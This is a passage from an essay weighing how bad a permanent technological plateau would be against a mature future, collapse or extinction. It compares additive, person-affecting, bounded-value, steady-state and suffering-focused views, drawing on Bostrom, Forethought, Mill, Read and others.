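The limit is much lower under other assumptions. If the new medicine added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. If it added the full 1,400 years but people valued each year 3% less than the year before, the limit would be about 44%. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

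If we count only people alive now, it hardly matters whether a plateau is permanent. A halt of 150 years and a halt of a million years are equally bad for them, because none would live to see the end of either.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) also focuses on people alive now, but mainly because nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Barnett would not delay AI by a decade to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, since nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in that decade. That figure is too high, because 170,000 deaths a day adds up to about 620 million in a decade, and faster progress would not prevent all of them. But one per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people, so if lives are all that count, Barnett's conclusion still holds as long as AI could prevent more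 than about one in eight of those deaths.

### Does value keep adding up?

The additive theory implies that people should accept some gambles that almost nobody would take. By Bostrom's figures, a guaranteed billion-year plateau is worth the same as a 1 in 10^36 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, so under this theory anyone offered slightly better odds should give up the plateau.

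*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests a milder version of this intuition. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. According to common sense, people should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of extinction, however good the better future would be.

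One way to explain that intuition is to suppose that value has an upper limit, so that each extra good life adds less as the total approaches it. For example, let n be the number of good lives and let the value of the future, as a share of the limit, be

n / (n + 10^15)

The billion-year plateau, with 10^16 lives, is then worth 91% of the maximum, while the 10,000-year plateau, with 10^12, is worth 0.1%. A plateau could therefore be nearly as good as the best future or nearly as bad as extinction, depending on how long it lasts and on the limit, which nobody has a principled way of choosing.

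Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers what to do when people are unsure whether value has a limit. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, it gives the common-sense utopia illustrative scores of 0.0001 if value has no limit and 0.8 on each of two theories in which it does. Someone who finds all three theories equally likely could average the scores to get about 0.53. Forethought warns that this method is arbitrary and that fairer ways of comparing the theories give more influence to the one without a limit. A plateau at today's level would also score lower than the common-sense utopia, which has little suffering and continues to make scientific and technological progress.

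Theories with a limit have a further problem if there are many alien civilisations whose welfare counts towards the same maximum. Everything humanity does would then be a very small addition to the total. A short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, so each extra human life would again add about as much as the last. To avoid this, the limit has to apply only to the difference that humanity makes.

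### Would the larger future be good?

Mature technology makes good lives possible, but people may not use it that way. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland quotes MacAskill's estimate that the expected value of civilisation's continuation is less than 1% of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill says that Ord thinks humanity has roughly an even chance of getting close to the best future if it avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries. Lifland's own estimate is about 15%.

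Forethought offers a simple model of why the expected value might be so low. Suppose the value of the future depends on five things, such as how people treat digital minds and how much diversity they preserve. Each gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the five scores multiplied together. The average score is 0.5, but the average value is only about 3% of the maximum, because one bad mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future.

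This pessimism does little to make a plateau look better, because one per cent of 10^52 is 10^50, which is still 10^34 times the value of a billion-year plateau. It does affect priorities, though. *Introducing Better Futures* supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future is then worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. "Surviving" here means avoiding a future of almost no value, so for anyone who values the future by adding up lives across the universe, a permanent plateau counts as a failure to survive.

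A plateau is better than further progress if the larger future would be bad on average. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is probably no limit to how bad things can get, even if there is a limit to how good they can get, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. The accessible universe has roughly 10^22 star systems. If a happy society around one star is already close to the upper limit of value, then even a tiny chance of suffering around all of them outweighs everything good. A society confined to Earth could never cause suffering on that scale. Anyone who reasons this way should prefer a plateau to expansion, and might prefer extinction to both. Forethought finds the possible preference for extinction strange and treats it as a problem for such theories.

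### The case for a stationary society

Mill thought a stationary economy would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". He disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of a society where everyone struggles to get ahead. He thought the best state was one in which nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears being pushed back by others. He could not see why people who already had more than they needed should double their consumption. He believed rich countries needed a fairer distribution of wealth instead, and suggested limiting how much anyone could inherit. He also wanted to leave room for solitude and wild nature, and saw no merit in ploughing up every meadow to feed a larger population that would be no happier.

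Daly argued from physics and ecology that the economy must stop growing at some point, because it takes resources from a planet that does not grow and returns waste to it. He thought people should aim for long lives, low birth rates and durable goods.

Most of this defends stable population and consumption, not a halt to invention. Mill doubted that all the machines invented by 1848 had lightened anyone's daily work, but he hoped that later ones would. On a technological plateau, people could still give up some income to work shorter hours, but only once, because output per hour would no longer rise. The fairer distribution, solitude and meadows that Mill wanted would be just as achievable as before.

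*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, by the philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author, attacks MacAskill's fear of stagnation more directly. They call "stagnation" a loaded word for any society without economic growth, and say that a steady state involves constant change, just not endless expansion. They also reject the idea that more happiness is always better. If 100 people have a happiness of 100 each, the total is 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness raises it to 20,000, while adding 20,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, with a happiness of 1 each, raises it to 30,000. The two think most people would see at once that the second change does not improve the world.

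They then compare two futures. In World A, 20 billion people live at the same time, wreck the planet and die out. In World B, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, making 10 billion in all. They prefer World B, although only half as many people ever live in it.

Both examples are good objections to judging a future only by its total, but they are weaker as a defence of a plateau, because Bostrom expects mature technology to bring better lives as well as more of them. World B has continuity in its favour, but nothing in the example suggests that its people would be worse off if they also discovered a cure for cancer. Read and a co-author argue for giving up some dangerous technologies altogether, as governments have agreed to do with biological and chemical weapons, but a world could follow that advice and keep inventing other things.

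The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, also values continuity. He sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. Extinction would end the whole project, while a plateau would hold back only part of it, especially the science that needs new instruments.

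### What a plateau would leave unsolved

People on a plateau could still end most extreme poverty and save many lives by spreading the technology that rich countries already have. But they could never cure dementia or slow ageing if that took new discoveries. About a trillion people would live during a 10,000-year plateau, and even the luckiest of them would die at about the same age as the luckiest people today.

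Today's lives may not be good enough to make a permanent plateau better than extinction. Lifland describes research in which people, mostly in rich countries, said which parts of their day they would skip if they could. Their bad experiences cancelled out 58% of the good ones. MacAskill concluded from such evidence that he would choose to live a random person's life today. Lifland, while admitting to having "basically no idea", guessed that about 40% of current lives contain more bad than good, and that extreme suffering is terrible enough to make the world bad overall for the people now in it. If that guess is right, an additive theory implies that a permanent plateau at today's level of welfare would be worse than extinction. Lifland expects the future to be good mainly because of AI and other new technology, which a plateau would rule out. Welfare could still rise on a plateau, though,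 if people fought fewer wars or treated one another better.

### The value of keeping options open

Bostrom argues that humanity may be badly confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, so it should preserve its ability to learn and change course. Economists call the value of keeping a choice available "option value". Extinction permanently removes every option, but people on a plateau may still be able to restart research, and nobody can be certain in advance that they never will.

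On the additive theory, that uncertainty accounts for nearly all of a plateau's value. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a plateau ends in a mature civilisation with 10^52 lives is worth 10^49 lives, compared with 10^16 for a billion years of the plateau itself. If four plateaus in five ended in renewed progress, entering one would lose only about a fifth of the expected value of a mature future. The delay itself would matter relatively little, since Bostrom counts even several million years as brief.

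How bad a plateau would be therefore depends heavily on its cause. A ban that each generation can repeal leaves people with most of their options, while a regime that uses AI to suppress inventors forever leaves them with hardly any. A repealable ban might even improve the future, if people used a long halt to reflect on their aims and learn to coordinate before inventing anything more dangerous. Read and a co-author suggest that some Indigenous societies were better than ours at this kind of deep collective reflection, which needed no advanced technology.

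The option to resume technological progress is of little use to people who destroy themselves first, and they would still have today's weapons during a plateau. Anyone who expects an expanding civilisation to cause more suffering than happiness also has reason to worry that a plateau might end.

### How the ethical views rank the outcomes

The table compares a permanent plateau at about today's standard of living with an unrecovered collapse and with extinction.

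| Ethical view | Order, from best to worst | Plateau compared with a good mature future |
|---|---|---|
| Value adds up across all lives | Usually plateau, collapse, extinction, with tiny differences as shares of the maximum | An almost total loss |
| Only people alive now count | Plateau, then collapse, then extinction, with large differences | Possibly centuries of life lost per person, if new medicine would have come in time |
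| Value has an upper limit | Plateau, collapse, extinction | A small loss if the plateau is long and comfortable, a large one if it is short |
| Humanity is a shared project (Adams) | Plateau, collapse, extinction | Discovery suffers, but much of the project continues |
| A steady society within nature's limits is the ideal (Mill, Daly, Read) | Plateau, collapse, extinction | A modest loss if everyone has enough |
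| Suffering outweighs happiness | Extinction may come first | Possibly better, because suffering stays on one planet |

The ranking is least certain in the first row. If a plateau society of eight billion people destroys itself after 10,000 years, its members will have lived a total of 8 × 10^13 years. If a collapse leaves 100 million farmers whose descendants survive for a million years, the total is slightly higher, at 10^14 years, though those lives would probably be harder and less healthy. If either condition might not be permanent, this comparison matters less than which society is more likely to resume progress. Baum and colleagues estimate roughly even odds of rebuilding industry after its loss, so a collapse with those odds could be better than a plateau under a regime that nobody can overthrow.
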